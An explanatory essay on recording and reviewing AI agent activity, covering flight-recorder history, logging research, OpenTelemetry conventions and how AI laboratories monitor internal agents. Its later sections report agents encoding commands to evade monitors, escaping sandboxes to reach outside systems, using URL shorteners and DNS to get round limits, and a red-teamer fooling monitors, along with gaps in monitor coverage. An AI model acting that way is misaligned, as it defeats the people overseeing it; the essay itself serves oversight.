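Cockpit voice recorders became compulsory on US airliners in 1966 and 1967. They capture the crew's conversation, radio calls, alarms and other sounds, continuously recording over the oldest audio. The first ones kept 30 minutes. In 2008 the FAA raised this to two hours for airlines, because some recordings began after the crew had started discussing the problem under investigation. According to the FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008), an association of regional airlines argued that 30 minutes was enough for flights that often lasted less than an hour.

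That argument left out how long people take to notice that something serious has happened. In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway on which other aircraft were waiting. It descended to about 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing. By the time Air Canada's officials learned how serious the incident was, the aircraft's recorder had overwritten the cockpit conversation, so investigators never heard what the pilots had said about what they saw.

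The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders the following year. In a letter supporting the change, the NTSB (2024) counted 33 other events with overwritten recordings, followed by at least 14 investigations hampered in the same way since 2018. One of the later investigations concerned Alaska Airlines flight 1282, which lost a panel from its fuselage shortly after takeoff from Portland in January 2024. The flight lasted only about 20 minutes, but its two-hour recorder kept running after landing and overwrote the audio from the flight. The NTSB also recommended that airlines tell crews and ground staff how to preserve a recording after a reportable event.

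The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000 for the unit alone. The rule covers only newly built aircraft, but a 2024 act of Congress gives airlines until May 2030 to upgrade most of the airliners they already fly.

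Pilots objected to the loss of privacy. Their unions feared leaks, discipline and prosecution, and some warned that crews would speak less openly if a recorder kept a full day of conversation. The FAA answered that its regulations bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that the value to investigators outweighed the remaining risk. It also acknowledged that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording in the airline's possession, which leaves much of the unions' complaint unanswered.

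### Where programmers put log statements

A log statement is a line of code that writes a message when the program reaches it. *An Exploratory Study of Log Placement Recommendation in an Enterprise System* (2021) examined 309,527 methods, the small units that make up Java programs, and found that only 7.7% contained a log statement. Half of those contained just one. Log statements appeared most often in branches, where the program chooses between two paths, and next most often in code that handles errors.

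*Log-based software monitoring* (2019), a review of the research, describes a study that sorted the log statements in two Microsoft systems into five types. Two types served regular monitoring. The other three recorded failed assumptions, errors that the program caught, and unexpected return values from functions. For these three, the programmer had anticipated that something might go wrong at that point and written a check for it.

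Many failures pass those checks without producing a log message. *The Sense of Logging in the Linux Kernel* (2022) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into three open-source systems. Only 35.6% to 42.1% of the resulting failures produced a log entry. Artificial faults may not resemble real ones, and the result depends on how well the tests exercise the program.

In *Be Conservative*, Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012) randomly sampled 250 failures that users had reported in five widely used programs, including the Apache web server, and found that existing logs were inadequate for diagnosing more than half. Most of the unlogged failures involved one of a small set of generic error patterns, such as an operating system call that returned an error. The programs could have recorded these errors without anyone predicting the particular fault.

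Yuan and colleagues built Errlog, a tool that finds such places in source code and adds log statements to them. The added statements slowed the programs by 1.4%. In a controlled test with programmers on selected failures, they cut diagnosis time by 60.7%. That exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but even a much smaller saving would justify the slowdown.

Errlog's patterns suit failures in which some component reports an error. In the retailer's deletion, every command succeeded, so no component reported one. Logs of what the agent had read and then lost from its context would have explained the deletion.

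Programmers also correct their logging after the fact. *The Sense of Logging in the Linux Kernel* cites a finding that developers changed 36% of log messages at least once as an afterthought. *Log Statements Generation via Deep Learning* (2023) reports that 20% to 45% of log statements were changed over the life of four applications, and describes developers weighing benefits against drawbacks case by case. These revisions improve later logs, but they can break the programs that read them.

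### The email log that cost extra

In June 2023, staff at the US State Department noticed unusual entries in MailItemsAccessed, a Microsoft 365 log that records when a person or program opens email. Through these entries, they discovered intruders whom Microsoft linked to China. The intruders had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, later found that the group had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

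At the time, Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a more expensive licence, which the State Department had bought. In July 2023, after public criticism, Microsoft said it would give standard customers detailed email access logs and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra charge. It also doubled their default retention period from 90 to 180 days. By February 2024, the additional logs were available to all US federal agencies.

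The theft was visible in a customer's records, but Microsoft never established how the intruders had obtained the key, partly because it no longer had logs from the relevant period. The FAA sets a minimum for what every airline must record, whereas which victims could detect this attack depended on Microsoft's pricing.

### Applying this to agents

Agent telemetry can have a gap much like the 737's missing rudder data. A tool call is like the pilot's control input, and the state of the database is like the position of the rudder. If a team records only one, the overseer has to assume that the connection between them worked, which is often what is in doubt. For actions that matter, a team should record what the agent requested and, independently, what changed.

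A fixed list of parameters transfers less well to AI agents. Altitude means the same thing on every aircraft, and the FAA can specify its range, accuracy and sampling rate years in advance. An agent may gain a new tool every week, and a field called "target" might hold a file name in one tool and a customer number in another. Accident investigators can also use physics to fill gaps, for instance by estimating the wind from radar positions, airspeed and heading. An overseer has no comparable laws for inferring the sub-agent's missing warning from the steps before and after it.

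The NTSB's 1987 approach to newer aircraft is the better model. It asked for a core list of parameters, plus others chosen for each design's unusual features when regulators approved it. The core was cheap to extend on those aircraft because their systems already shared data over a digital connection. One manufacturer estimated that selecting more of that data to record would cost $10,000 to $15,000 for an entire fleet. An agent's harness is similar to that connection, since it can save every call, argument and result that passes through it, whatever the tool, just as Errlog logs generic errors without knowing their cause. Whoever adds a tool can then decide what else to record for it, such as the old values of the rows it may delete.

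Agent developers can also change what they record faster than airlines can. An aircraft can stay in service for more than 40 years, and the FAA's 2008 rule shows how long a known gap can last when closing it means rewiring a fleet. A company can add a field to its harness in an afternoon. Such quick changes can also easily drop a field, so each new tool or harness version needs a short test run, after which someone checks that every expected field arrived and that a person can still read it.

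## What agent products and tracing standards record by default

A company that adopts an agent usually starts with the vendor's default telemetry settings. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature model for governing them. For many companies without one, those defaults will probably determine what an investigator can learn.

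Several of those vendors use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared telemetry formats, which let a company send records from one vendor's agent to another vendor's storage and viewing software. The project's conventions for generative AI list the fields a record can contain and set a requirement level for each.

### What the conventions ask for

OpenTelemetry defines its conventions in two documents from April 2026, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. They describe a run as a tree of spans, with one for the agent at the top and one for each model call and tool call below it. Software must include required fields, and must include conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds, such as the operation ending in an error. It should normally include recommended fields, and it leaves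 out opt-in fields until the user turns them on.

| Span | Always required | Required or recommended when available | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Operation, provider | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID; model; token counts | System instructions, input messages |
| Model call | Operation, provider | Model requested and model that answered; temperature and seed; token counts; why the model stopped | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
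| Tool call | Operation | Tool's name, type and description; call ID | Arguments, result |
| Document search | Operation | ID of the data source; number of results requested | Search query, documents found |

With the opt-in fields off, an overseer can see which model answered, how many tokens it used and which tools ran. This is enough to investigate a slow or expensive agent. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a post from May 2026, opens with an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The developer can use span durations to find out whether the model, a tool or a retry caused the delay, without any message text.

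Some gaps remain even after a team opts in. The field for a tool's result covers only successful calls. A failed call must have an error type, but this is a short category such as "timeout". The full error message may appear only in the next model call, where the harness passes it back to the model. For a document search, the conventions expect at least an ID and a relevance score for each document. If the retailer's agent had found the company's notes through such a search, those two values wouldn't show whether the notes mentioned blank dates.

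The recorded provider name can also be misleading. Several companies offer models through interfaces compatible with OpenAI's, and the tracing software may record OpenAI as the provider when another company ran the model. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the model names and the server address as well.

### One tool call in two versions

The command that deleted the retailer's customers might produce the following span. The field names are simplified and the values are invented.

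| Field | Content capture off | Content capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Execute tool | Execute tool |
| Tool | Shell | Shell |
| Call ID | call_71 | call_71 |
| Duration | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Error | None | None |
| Arguments | Absent | python remove_inactive.py |
| Result | Absent | 12,400 records deleted |

With capture on, an overseer can see the script's name and the number of deletions, and look for the earlier tool call in which the agent wrote the script.

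Neither version shows who approved the command, which database account the script used or what the deleted rows contained. The late-November 2026 field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no generative AI field for an approval, a permission, the person who started the run or the state of a system before and after an action. It has fields for the agent's name and version, and for an evaluator's scores for the agent's answer. A team can therefore turn on every field in the list and still be unable to check a rule about who may approve deletions, as Nian and colleagues' result implies. The team would have to add its own fields or take the information from the harness and the database.

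### Why the text is off

OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive, storing them can be expensive, regulations may restrict them, and the people who monitor a system's performance may have no right to read its users' messages. OpenTelemetry also warns that tool arguments and results may be sensitive. If an agent opens a configuration file that contains a database password, the password becomes part of a tool result, and content capture would copy it into the tracing system.

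Cost is the weakest of these reasons if the harness stores each message once, since text is cheap to store. But the conventions' input field holds the whole conversation sent to the model, so filling it on every call causes the hundredfold growth estimated earlier for a run of 200 calls. Tracing services may also limit the size of a field, and software may offer to shorten messages to fit, which could remove an instruction that an investigator needs.

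The repetition is useful because each copy shows the model's input at that step. The conventions require the messages to be in the order the model received them.

Tool definitions are opt-in because of their size. They describe each tool the model could have used, including tools it never called. Without them, an investigator may not know whether the agent had a safer tool and ignored it, such as one that archives customer records instead of deleting them. The November field list is less strict than the April text, because it advises against recording only the optional parts of a definition by default.

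Under the April document, a team can leave content out, store it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers storage on the spans best suited to places such as test environments, where volume is manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met. For live systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry, it recommends separate storage, which can have its own access controls.

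Separate storage also fits agents that can do serious damage, because engineers can keep their speed charts without gaining access to customers' messages. It takes some care to set up. OpenTelemetry advises running the upload step even when the sampler discards the span, which saves text that would otherwise be lost, but the reference to that text may disappear with the span. Because the upload step receives both the text and the span, a team can have it save the run's identifier beside the text. As of April, OpenTelemetry's document still listed a common format for the references as future work.

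Leaving out message content by default makes sense for a general-purpose tracing library, because its developers don't know what the messages will contain or who will be able to read them. A company that lets an agent delete customer records knows both, so it has much less reason to keep that default.

The timing of the sampling decision also limits which spans a rule can select. The conventions list the fields that software should supply when a span starts, so that a sampler can use them. For a model call, these include the provider and the requested model. For a tool call, the only field listed is the operation. A sampler could usually get the tool's name from the span's title, but the arguments may not be available yet. The retailer could write a rule that keeps every shell command, but a rule that keeps only commands accessing the customer table would have to run later or use information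 the conventions don't list for the start of a span.

### A standard that keeps changing

The conventions remain unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", which means that names and meanings can still change. Greptime (2026), a database company's review from May, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41:

| Version | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | A new format for chat history; a new name for the provider field |
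| 1.38 | Evaluation results, tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | Conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools |
| 1.40 | Spans for document searches; counts of tokens reused from a cache |
| 1.41 | Reasoning token counts; the tool's name in the title of a tool span |

The new chat format in 1.37 replaced a design that recorded each message as a separate event. According to Greptime, long conversations generated so many events that people found them painful to search and connect. Keeping the messages in one field makes a conversation easier to follow but makes the records larger.

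In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository with version 1.42.0. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, found that as of August 21 the new repository was still in "Development" and had no official release. Both OpenTelemetry's *Moved* and the field list from late November direct readers of the old pages to the new repository.

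Updating the tracing software doesn't necessarily switch an agent to the newer format. Under the April documents, software that already emits version 1.36 or earlier should keep doing so by default and offer the newer format as a setting. This avoids breaking customers' dashboards, but it also means that two agents in the same company can use different names for the same thing. One might store the provider under "gen_ai.system" and the other under "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the new name would silently miss the first agent's runs. The older format may also lack the tool-call details added in 1.38.

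Even agents using the same version may record different things, because someone has to write the code that creates each span. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add tool spans by hand where automatic tracing doesn't cover them. If they don't, the trace can look complete but omit an action. OpenTelemetry (2026) similarly warned in a November 10 blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The short test run recommended earlier for each new tool would expose such gaps.

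### Defaults in shipped products

In VS Code Copilot, the coding assistant in Microsoft's code editor, exporting telemetry and capturing content are separate settings. According to OpenTelemetry, turning on export provides model names, token counts and durations, but no prompts or tool arguments. Turning on content capture adds the full messages, the system prompt, the tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls. A company that turns on only export will see its dashboard fill with spans and could easily mistake them for a full record.

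The default destinations are also poorly suited to later investigations. Copilot sends the data to an address on the developer's machine, where an agent with enough access could damage it. The viewer in OpenTelemetry's walkthrough runs in a container that the suggested command deletes when the viewer stops. OpenTelemetry recommends this viewer for local development, and it works well for that, but a company that needs the records a month later has to send them somewhere more durable.

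Coding agents also differ in the form of telemetry they export. As of May 2026, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both exported log events and metrics, and Claude Code also had traces, which were still in testing. Codex's log events and metrics covered model requests, tool calls and sessions. Metrics are totals and distributions, such as the number of tokens used in an hour, and can't show what happened in one run. Log events can, but an investigator may need shared identifiers to work out which events belong together. A trace already links a sub-agent's steps to the agent that started it. The post doesn't say what content either product records by default.

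A company can also record traffic at a gateway, a service that sits between its agents and the model providers. TrueFoundry sells one, so Wang has a commercial interest in recommending it, but he acknowledges that it records only the model traffic that passes through it. Tools that run inside the application and calls that bypass the gateway need their own telemetry. The gateway's exports can contain request and response text, which TrueFoundry offers an option to exclude. The company's separate harness, TrueForge, produces events for model messages, tool responses and approvals.

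The table compares the standard with these products. "Not listed" means the documentation doesn't mention the item, although the product may record it elsewhere.

| Record | OpenTelemetry conventions (April–November 2026) | VS Code Copilot export (May 2026) | TrueFoundry gateway export (August 2026) | TrueForge events (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | On, if the software creates tool spans | On once export is enabled | On for traffic through the gateway | On |
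| Tool arguments | Off, optional | Off, optional | Optional, within request and response text | Not listed separately |
| Tool results | Off, optional | Off, optional | Optional, within request text | On |
| Reasoning | Token count; no separate text field | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Environment state | No generative AI field | Not listed | Unavailable for local tools | Not listed |
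| Person or account | No generative AI field | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Approval | No generative AI field | Not listed | Not listed | On |

The approval row is encouraging because it shows that a harness can routinely record approvals. However, Wang doesn't claim that TrueForge uses the latest OpenTelemetry conventions, and those conventions have no standard field for approvals. A company that moves these events into a shared tracing system would need to add a custom field and make sure its searches and dashboards recognise it.

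The environment row is harder to fill with the agent's records. For a customer database, the company still needs the database's own log and backups, whichever agent it buys.

### What customers get of the reasoning

Content capture can store reasoning only in the form in which the provider returns it, and a company may receive any of four things:

| What the provider returns | What the company can do with it |
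|---|---|
| Full text | Read it, search it and compare it with the agent's actions |
| Summary | Look for a likely motive, without being able to check what the summary leaves out |
| Encrypted block | Save it and return it to the provider, without reading it |
| Nothing | Infer a motive from the agent's inputs, actions and visible replies |

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the full text of the model's reasoning, since it generates every token itself. Customers of hosted models often can't, because Anthropic gives developers at most a summary with an encrypted copy, and OpenAI withholds the text.

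The retailer might read in a summary that the agent "identified inactive accounts and prepared a deletion script". That would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had noticed the blank dates. The original text might have mentioned them in a sentence that the summarising model left out. The retailer can't check, because it doesn't have the original.

An encrypted block is worth saving in case the provider agrees to decrypt it for an investigation. With content capture off, the tracing system may never receive the block, so the harness should archive it separately. The company still depends on the provider's cooperation, which is awkward if the two disagree about whose mistake caused the damage.

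OpenTelemetry's reasoning token count adds very little. It could show that the model wrote 3,000 reasoning tokens before one command and 50 before another. A high count might equally mean that the agent struggled with the blank dates or that it spent a long time on the script's layout.

Withholding reasoning also limits routine checks. A company with the full text could search thousands of runs for cases where an agent mentioned missing data and continued anyway. With only summaries, the search would miss any case where the summary left out the remark. The provider can search its own copies of the full text, but it may not know that a blank date means a phone customer at this retailer.

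Providers impose these restrictions because a competitor could use a strong model's reasoning to train a cheaper one, and because raw reasoning may contain material that the provider wouldn't allow in an answer. These are reasonable concerns about showing the text to every customer, but they are less convincing as reasons to refuse it to an investigator after a serious incident, when the provider could release the reasoning from one run under confidentiality.

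In the meantime, a company can ask the agent to state its purpose in ordinary output before each consequential action. Wang and colleagues describe a research system that similarly records intent, observation, inference, evidence and changes of plan at each step of a run. The company can read such statements without the provider's help, but they are weaker evidence than the original reasoning, because the model writes them for an audience and may leave out a doubt it expressed elsewhere. Still, if the agent wrote "blank dates mean no activity" before running its script, the retailer would at least know which assumption to investigate.

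### The same gaps in research systems

Research on agent logging has a similar weakness around reasoning and permissions. For their November 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies, which they chose by narrowing an initial collection of 117 papers and adding recent ones. They marked each of the 16 studies that dealt mainly with how to produce logs yes or no on ten criteria, covering where the system recorded, what it recorded and how.

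The definitions are fairly strict. A system counts as recording inputs and results only if it keeps their content, so a timestamp and a success code aren't enough. Prompts and responses don't count as reasoning unless the system also records an explicit plan or rationale. An agent's name doesn't count as permission information, because it doesn't show what the agent was allowed to do. By these standards, a default Copilot export would score yes on runtime details such as token counts and no on inputs and results.

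The research systems commonly kept inputs and results, which makes them more informative than the product defaults. This may be because researchers need that content to study what happened, and usually have no customer data that could end up in the log when they test an agent on prepared tasks. A vendor has to choose one default for companies with very different data and legal duties.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fewer systems record reasoning and permissions because logging software can observe a tool call as it happens, but someone has to expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action. One system they describe attaches permissions at a shared gateway, where it links each action to the authority that one agent delegated to another. At the retailer, such a link could show whether the sub-agent had permission only to read the notes or also to change the database.

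Coverage of communication between agents was also uneven. Separate records of each agent's actions don't establish which message led to which action, so a log also needs to preserve the relationship between the agents. The retailer would need to connect the sub-agent's reading of the notes to the one-line reply, and the reply to the main agent's script. Without a shared identifier, an investigator with two complete transcripts might have to match them by time, which becomes unreliable when many sub-agents run at once.

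Most of the 16 systems collected their logs from inside the agent's software. Fewer intercepted activity from outside, at a point such as a gateway or the operating system, and only a few did both. Collecting logs from outside is becoming easier. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of a tool that observes running Linux applications without changing their source code, using the same operating-system technology as AgentSight, described earlier. Such tools give a company a second source of records when a vendor's harness omits something, although they still have to link what they record to the agent's request.

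The survey can't show how many commercial products have these gaps, because it covers only sixteen studies, its search favoured major academic venues, and its selection rules excluded product documentation without enough technical and experimental detail. A "yes" means only that a system records some information of that kind. The record may be incomplete, and a company using the system may have switched it off.

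## What AI laboratories record and review of their own agents

AI laboratories can see evidence that their customers can't, because they run the model and usually the harness too, and can keep the full reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold from developers. How much they learn depends on which transcripts they store, which ones software scans, which actions software blocks before they happen, and which cases a person reads. In August 2026, after models from both companies had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had been scanning some areas much less closely than others.

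### What the laboratories store

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million stored transcripts. These included evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, sub-agent logs, and runs from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed them. A person reading one of these a minute without a break would need more than 17 years to finish, so at this scale people read only the transcripts that software selects.

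OpenAI also keeps reasoning from training. This allowed it to go back through the reasoning from one training run, for its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and measure how often agents had sent each other unauthorised messages. The overall rate hardly changed during the run, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

Stored reasoning is useful only if the model writes honestly in it, and training can change that. If a score depends on the content of the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers the score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally used the model's chain of thought because of several misconfigurations. Anthropic has since added technical measures to make this less likely. A laboratory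 needs to record which runs had this fault, because an investigator may have less reason to trust the reasoning of models trained in them.

Transcripts also leave out much of what happens on the machine. Both companies are adding records from the host computers, and OpenAI is setting a common minimum for logs of accounts, permissions and network activity across its research systems.

### Coding agents came first

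In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and reasoning. OpenAI sent the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups.

The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during OpenAI's deliberate tests. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. There were about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read carefully, so human reviewers received at most about one conversation in 20,000 through these alerts. Some of the agents OpenAI caught had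 encoded their commands to get around monitors, and others had tried to upload files to the public internet.

OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is reassuring but not a demanding test, because employees tend to notice blatant cases. Anything that both the employees and the monitor missed would not appear in either count.

Synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that researchers write to include harmful actions, are a better test because the researchers know what the monitor should find. By spring 2026, Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged such transcripts, but not how often the transcripts then reached a person. The difference could be large. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a later filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what they receive. Only 54% of the attacks would lead to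 any action, although the company could accurately report a detection rate of 90%.

Anthropic's monitoring also began with coding agents. Its April 2026 update on alignment risk covered asynchronous monitoring, which reviews actions after they happen. It also covered measures that can prevent actions, including sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and AI-assisted reviews of code changes.

Evaluations received less attention. In the August 31 post, Anthropic writes that it monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but that in general "we only conducted automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact". It does not give the sample size. If Anthropic reviewed 10% of transcripts and a failure occurred in three independent runs, the sample would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. OpenAI had a similar weakness. It had focused its monitoring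 of reasoning on internal coding and did less of it for research workloads such as training and evaluations.

The omission mattered because these evaluations ran with fewer safeguards than the companies' products. Both laboratories turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests so they could measure a model's full hacking ability. That justifies removing the filters, but not leaving transcripts unread, because a monitor can read them after the run without affecting the model's score.

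### What changed in summer 2026

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no run in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had made use of several misconfigurations.

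Blocking is harder to add to reinforcement learning. If blocked runs earn lower scores, the model may learn to avoid being noticed instead of to stay within its limits. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its classifier to avoid encouraging this, but doesn't explain how. Most training has resumed, but as of August 31, some high-risk environments (the practice tasks and the software around them) were still waiting for a manual review or a newer classifier.

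Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". This left some use uncovered, and the company was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for security specialists on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks.

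In its technical report, OpenAI sets the goal of monitoring every workload in which a model can use tools. By August, it had extended its monitoring of reasoning to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. The monitors check reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and destructive behaviour. OpenAI is also restricting network access from its research systems and building tools to halt evaluations for a particular agent, task or type of workload.

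OpenAI claims that if the monitors it was running by August had been in place earlier, they would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had discussed much of their activity in text. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the agents had done, and an alert doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. In June, a different monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in an evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

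| Agents | Machine review before July 2026 | Machine review by the end of August 2026 | Real-time controls | When a person is alerted or reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal use | Coding agents, after the fact | Most internal use of frontier models, after the fact | Sandboxes or classifiers for the most autonomous uses | After a monitor flags activity |
| Anthropic, evaluations | Generally a sample, after the fact | Recent internal tests of unreleased models | Classifier blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access | When the classifier blocks an action |
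| Anthropic, training | Automated review of environments | The same, with stricter certification | A similar classifier in higher-risk environments | When software flags an environment |
| OpenAI, internal coding | 99.9% of traffic, as of March | Continuing | Not described | Within 30 minutes for severe cases |
| OpenAI, training and evaluations | Less coverage than coding | Expanding towards all work with tools | Network limits; staff can end a run | Notice within 30 minutes as a goal; immediate page for the most severe alerts |

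OpenAI already offers customers a form of real-time review in Codex, called auto-review. Another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. The evaluations had not used auto-review, but in preliminary experiments OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested from the incident.

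### What happens after an alert

A 30-minute target is useful against an agent that works towards a harmful result over days. It would not have saved the retailer's customer records, because the script that deleted them finished in forty seconds. OpenAI's target also counts time only from when the monitor surfaces the activity, so any earlier delay adds to the total response time.

An AI agent can keep running long after a monitor flags it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report about an agent that reached an external chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A company that published only its detection time would leave out most of the time the agent could still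 act.

Reviewers can also reject a correct alert. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The staff were under pressure because, by spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to decide each flagged case. During a freeze of roughly a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

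Under its new rule, OpenAI expects the teams that receive a page to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the better default for severe alerts, since an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, while a missed intrusion may harm another company. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation if nobody responds. To make either rule open to scrutiny, the laboratory needs to record who reviewed an alert, what they saw and why they dismissed it.

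These monitors also look mainly for misconduct, so they may miss an honest mistake like the one the retailer's agent made. Anthropic's threat model for misalignment likewise excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, as thezvi points out. Companies that use agents therefore can't assume that a laboratory's monitoring would find the failures that concern them most.

The reviews do find behaviour less dramatic than scheming. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

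### Google DeepMind and Meta

As of spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be the only laboratories that had published details of how they review their internal agents' transcripts after the fact. Google DeepMind and Meta had given no comparable figures for the share of agent activity they scanned, the time before a person saw an alert, or the results. They may have capable but undescribed systems, but outsiders can't compare them with Anthropic's and OpenAI's without those figures.

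Both companies did give information to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models. METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and is the closest thing to a common assessment of the four.

### What METR could see

For the May report, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, including how the companies used the models internally. According to the summary of the findings in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The summary covers the companies as a group, so it does not show whether Google's monitors were better than Meta's.

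The most direct evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks working inside Anthropic. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent usually has to plan in text that a monitor can read. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and judged that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

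This supports one of Anthropic's main arguments in the Risk Report, that monitoring would probably prevent the worst outcomes. In thezvi's paraphrase, a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much that a monitor would catch it at least once. The argument holds only where a monitor reads the reasoning. Thezvi objects that Anthropic had run about 141,000 evaluations with unintended internet access and noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The transcripts of those evaluations had been recorded, but nobody had searched them for the problem. Monitoring has widened since then, which partly answers the objection, but how fully depends on what remains unmonitored.

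METR's review of the Risk Report, published in October, was less favourable than the summary of the May report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

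They also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, and these led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader therefore knows that the public account is too favourable but can't tell by how much, or whether the August changes would have fixed the problems in those examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review entirely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, did not inspect the monitoring software for it, and describe it as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

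METR saw much more of OpenAI's system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of testing from July 21. Kaufman works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitors' prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They estimated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and investigated whether agents could, in principle, disable or subvert the monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities.

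Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that monitoring covers roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.9% that OpenAI reported in March, because OpenAI counted only coding traffic. The broader estimate is more relevant to an overseer who wants to know how much agent activity goes unmonitored, and it puts that share at roughly 6% to 25%. The gaps are unlikely to be random. If they are concentrated in unusual setups, a failure that occurs only in those setups could escape detection every time.

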